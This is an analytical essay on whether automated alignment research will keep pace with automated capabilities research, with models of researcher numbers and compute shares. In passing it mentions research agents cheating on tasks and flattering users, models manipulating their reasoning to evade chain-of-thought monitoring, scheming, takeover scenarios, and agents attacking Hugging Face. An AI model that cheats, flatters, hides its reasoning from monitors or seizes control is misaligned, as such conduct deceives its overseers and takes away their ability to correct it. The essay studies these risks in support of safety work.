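The history of the field offers some support. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole. RLHF, an alignment technique, was also the key to training the first AI assistants. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, became possible only after developers built models that reason this way.

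The two fields also share some obstacles. A research agent that cheats on coding tasks will waste a capabilities researcher's time as well as an alignment researcher's. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that asks an AI system for a plan to build more capable AI. If the system flatters the company by building on the company's mistaken ideas, the plan will fail. Until developers can stop models from cheating and flattering, the capabilities loop will also be slower.

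This argument works well for running experiments, but less well for deciding what to measure. Cotton-Barratt takes seriously the possibility that a lot of empirical research will be automated before other kinds of research can be automated well. If that happens, a single system could automate nearly all of capabilities research and still leave much of alignment research to people.

### Reasons to expect it in time

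To be useful, an automated alignment researcher has to arrive early enough to help with the models that need it, but it can arrive after automated capabilities research.

Leike argued that developers can tolerate an inefficient automated alignment researcher because it doesn't have to win customers. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments also tend to need much less computing power than capabilities experiments, so a developer could run many of them even if most of its chips were busy. In the blackmail project, for example, the training data that worked best contained only three million tokens. The computing advantage could disappear if the first stage of training produced scheming models, because researchers might then have to repeat that stage in many different ways, which would be extremely expensive.

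Developers can also make a special effort to automate alignment tasks, as Leike's team planned to do. Carlsmith adds that, even without making AI systems good at alignment research sooner, people can prepare to use that ability heavily as soon as it appears, for instance by having problems, tests and computing power ready. Automated empirical research could then help with conceptual research. Research agents could try thousands of versions of debate, including ones no human has thought of, and see which most often lead an uninformed judge to the right answer.

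The other advantage is time. In the AXRP interview, Leike accepted that a system good enough to do alignment research could probably also improve its own capabilities, and that a developer could use those improvements to train a much more capable model. But large training runs usually take a few months, and people can use the current system for alignment research while they wait.

Suppose a new model takes nine months of capabilities research and three months of training, and preparing to align it takes ten months of alignment research. The alignment work is ready two months before the model. Now suppose AI makes capabilities research 20 times as fast and alignment research five times as fast. If training also became 20 times as fast, the next model would arrive in 18 days, but the alignment research would take two months. If training still took three months, the model would arrive after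 about three and a half months, and the alignment work would be ready six weeks early.

So a fixed training time can matter more than the difference between the two speed-ups. But some alignment research can't begin until the model exists, because researchers have to test the model itself. If half the work has to wait, the developer will need another month after training ends, and may be tempted to skip the remaining work. Developers can also make an existing model more capable with additional reinforcement learning, without waiting for a new training run.

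Carlsmith expects that any AI system able to seize control could also do alignment research as well as top human experts. It would probably need to do such research at some point to make sure that its successors shared its goals. If this is right, someone will have a system capable of the research before people lose control.

Byrnes disagreed, arguing that a million fast-thinking AI systems with the abilities of Stalin would probably have a better chance of taking over than of solving alignment. The systems doing alignment research might also have to work under safety restrictions that slow them down, while systems trying to take over would ignore such restrictions. Carlsmith conceded that there might be a range of ability in which AI systems could take over but couldn't solve alignment, though he didn't consider it the most important case. Neither offered evidence on how wide that range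 might be.

### Does automation help the smaller field more?

Leike gave another reason for optimism in 2023. The community trying to make AI more capable was already large compared with the alignment community. If AI took over many of the tasks the two communities share, he thought an equal benefit to both would help alignment more because its community was smaller.

That year, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* that the world had about 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers. These numbers are rough, and both fields have changed since, but they are good enough to test the argument.

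The table gives each field's output as the number of researchers needed to produce it without AI. It uses the output formula from the section on what "human-level" can mean, 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of people's working time that AI takes over.

| Assumption | Capabilities research | Alignment research | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No automation** | 100,000 | 300 | 333 to 1 |
| **AI takes over 90% of the work in both fields** | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 333 to 1 |
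| **Each field gains 100,000 AI researchers** | 200,000 | 100,300 | 2 to 1 |
| **AI takes over 95% of capabilities work and 80% of alignment work** | 2,000,000 | 1,500 | 1,333 to 1 |
| **The same, but 900 people move from capabilities to alignment** | 1,982,000 | 6,000 | 330 to 1 |

If "benefit equally" means that AI takes over the same share of the work in both fields, Leike's argument fails. Both fields produce ten times as much as before, so the ratio between their outputs stays the same, but the absolute gap grows from the work of about 100,000 researchers to that of about a million.

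The argument succeeds if both fields get the same number of AI researchers. Adding 100,000 to each would only double the output of capabilities research but would multiply that of alignment research by more than 300. Automation doesn't guarantee an equal split, so a developer would have to decide to run as many copies of its model on alignment as on capabilities.

Leike also wondered how many easy ways of making AI more efficient were left for capabilities researchers to find. But diminishing returns favor alignment, the smaller field, only if returns diminish faster in capabilities research. If doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 40% in either field, for example, a tenfold increase in labor makes progress about three times as fast in both.

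With unequal automation, the number of researchers in each field makes no difference to which one speeds up more. The result depends only on how much of the work is left for people. If 5% is left in capabilities research and 20% in alignment research, capabilities research speeds up four times as much:

0.20/0.05 = 4

When automation is nearly complete, small changes in the share of work automated can change this ratio a lot. If AI took over 99% of capabilities work instead of 95%, with alignment still at 80%, capabilities research would speed up 20 times as much as alignment research, instead of four times as much. If AI took over 90% of alignment work instead of 80%, with capabilities still at 95%, the ratio would fall from four to two.

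Because alignment is a small field, it would take few new researchers to enlarge it substantially. In the last row of the table, less than 1% of capabilities researchers switch to alignment, and this is enough to undo the effect of unequal automation. In practice it would be harder, since the remaining alignment work would consist mostly of the tasks AI is worst at, and a good engineer might not be good at those either.

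### The division of computing power

The calculation so far assumes that researchers have all the computing power they need. A slightly more realistic version treats labor and computing power as equally important, so that a field's speed-up is:

√(increase in labor × increase in computing power)

Doubling either one makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. An economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes the same relationship between computing power and progress in capabilities research. In the model, if a developer halves the share of its computing power that it uses for capabilities research, progress slows by only 29%.

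EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives a starting figure, for the week of July 13 to 20. Suppose alignment gets 6% of a developer's research computing power, capabilities research gets the other 94%, and the total stays the same. AI again takes over 95% of the capabilities work and 80% of the alignment work, so labor increases 20-fold in capabilities and fivefold in alignment.

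| Alignment's share of computing power | Speed-up of capabilities research | Speed-up of alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| **6%** | 4.5 times | 2.2 times |
| **12%** | 4.3 times | 3.2 times |
| **20%** | 4.1 times | 4.1 times |
| **33%** | 3.8 times | 5.2 times |

Raising alignment's share of computing power from 6% to 20% evens out the two speed-ups and makes capabilities research about 8% slower than it would have been. The small size of alignment research does help here, because moving a small part of capabilities researchers' computing power to alignment researchers more than triples what they have.

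This encouraging result depends on computing power being a good substitute for labor. The formula gives computing power an exponent of one-half. If computing power mattered much less, with an exponent of one-quarter against three-quarters for labor, alignment would need about 80% of it to keep up. If it mattered much more, with an exponent of three-quarters, 9% would be enough.

The more optimistic figure is more plausible for empirical research than for conceptual research. A team with more chips can run more experiments, but a researcher who doesn't know what to measure won't get much further with three times as many chips. Conceptual tasks are also a large part of what AI can't yet take over, so alignment could fall behind in a way that more computing power would do little to fix.

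### The evidence in late 2026

In its September announcement, OpenAI said that it couldn't assume alignment would keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

In an essay published the same day, Pachocki goes further, warning that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in general intelligence. This implies that keeping pace would not be enough. Pachocki argues that smarter models work with more abstract ideas and face situations less like their training, which makes it harder to be sure they will apply the values people taught them. Each new model may therefore need more alignment research than the last.

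Existing methods can also stop working. OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring to check how its models behave, but its evaluations show that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without written reasoning. Their reasoning also increasingly overlaps with their messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, and doing so could teach a model to hide its intentions. The two-field model doesn't allow for methods that stop working, because it assumes that completed research stays useful.

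Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, thanks to advances OpenAI had long been working on. OpenAI prioritizes both automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement, and has put off making its models better at mathematics research because it considers these two more urgent. If Pachocki is right that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress, developers will also have a practical reason to invest in it.

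In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike says that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt says that basic scalable oversight methods have worked better than expected, but that people have put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. His remark suggests that alignment could lag for lack of effort, even where progress is possible.

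The few published figures on computing power support the same conclusion. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power in that week of July, and that AI-driven research and development used about 12%. These figures do not show how much of the AI-driven work concerned safety. If that share was also 6%, AI-driven safety work would have used less than 1% of the total. The real share could be much higher or lower, and the estimates cover only one week. Computing power may also understate the amount of safety research, since safety experiments need little of it. Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if developers agreed to slow down together.

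OpenAI has spent more on supervision since its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its new monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead, according to Constantin (2026). That is a substantial amount, but monitoring current models does not by itself produce new ways to align their successors.

Published forecasts indicate the order only indirectly. OpenAI's date of March 2028 is for an AI researcher that could work on either alignment or capabilities, which implies that the two abilities will arrive together. Africa made separate forecasts for different kinds of alignment work. In the moderate scenario, by mid-2027 AI systems can do week-long tasks on their own, and people can hand over open-ended machine learning experiments completely, but not a full cycle of research. In the aggressive scenario, researchers spend most or all of their time managing AI systems by then. Africa also expected much smaller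 gains in turning vague worries into precise questions. These forecasts suggest that AI will automate the work the two fields share before the rest of alignment research.

AI systems may become equally good at alignment and capabilities engineering at about the same time, but they are likely to take longer to match experts at choosing what to measure. Capabilities research appears to be ahead in its use of AI, at least by share of computing power. Only capabilities research has a careful outside estimate of how much AI speeds it up, so the size of the difference in speed-up is unknown.

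### What people propose if alignment falls behind

Developers would first have to notice that alignment was behind. Dai suggested to Leike that OpenAI train AI systems in parallel on every kind of reasoning that alignment research needs, instead of starting with the easiest. If models were learning one kind much more slowly than the others, the company would find out early. Otherwise, Dai feared, it might end up with AI that was at least human-level at everything except philosophy.

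Cotton-Barratt would try to speed up the automation of conceptual research directly. Besides building benchmarks, people could collect examples of good conceptual work to train models on, find ways for models to learn more from existing examples, and write software that helps models make better use of their abilities. Cotton-Barratt thinks this would probably be good overall but calls it somewhat fraught, because better conceptual research could also contribute to dangerous technologies.

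A second group of proposals would reserve computing power or money for safety. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, proposes minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. OpenAI's 20% pledge was an early example, and its history shows why such a promise needs a clear definition and somebody to check it.

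Gan models where the computing power for safety research should come from. The model starts with a developer that uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. In one scenario, this carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the risk to 51%. Early work helps most because what researchers learn makes all later models safer.

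Also allowing the developer to take computing power from capabilities research would lower the risk by less than one additional percentage point. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time, but it also means more months with each dangerous AI model and a longer wait for customers who want better ones. Capabilities research becomes the better source if it uses more than about 64% of the computing power. According to Gan, one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to something other than paying customers. In the model, a company like that would do better to take computing power from capabilities research.

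The risks in Gan's model are assumptions, not estimates of how dangerous AI is. The model also assumes that more computing power for safety reliably produces more knowledge about safety. The two-field model shares this assumption, which is more believable for experiments than for conceptual research.

The remaining option is to slow down capabilities research. Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and wants companies to slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards. Governments would then make the standards mandatory, and outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce them. Pachocki sees one strong argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI, but says this must not become an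 excuse for recklessness.

Carlsmith considers restraint extremely important even if people succeed in automating alignment research. Automation reduces how much extra time they need, but rushing all of the research while capabilities grow explosively would still be very dangerous. Carlsmith doubts that a long global pause is achievable, which is one reason to automate alignment research.

A partial slowdown can have little overall effect, as OpenAI found in August 2026. After finding early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted work on it to more secure systems. The following week, OpenAI's reinforcement learning projects used 59% less computing power on Astra-class models but 17% more on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that people discussing the pace of AI progress should also consider where restricted computing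 power will go.

Gan cites an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for spending the time gained by slower development on safety research. A regulator would need to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, which Gan notes is difficult because real safety research, such as the work on RLHF, can also make models more capable.

Developers could slow capabilities research enough to help without stopping progress. In the version of the two-field model without limits on computing power, AI makes capabilities research 20 times as fast and alignment research five times as fast. For both fields to speed up equally, capabilities research would have to run at a quarter of its possible speed, which would still be five times as fast as before automation.
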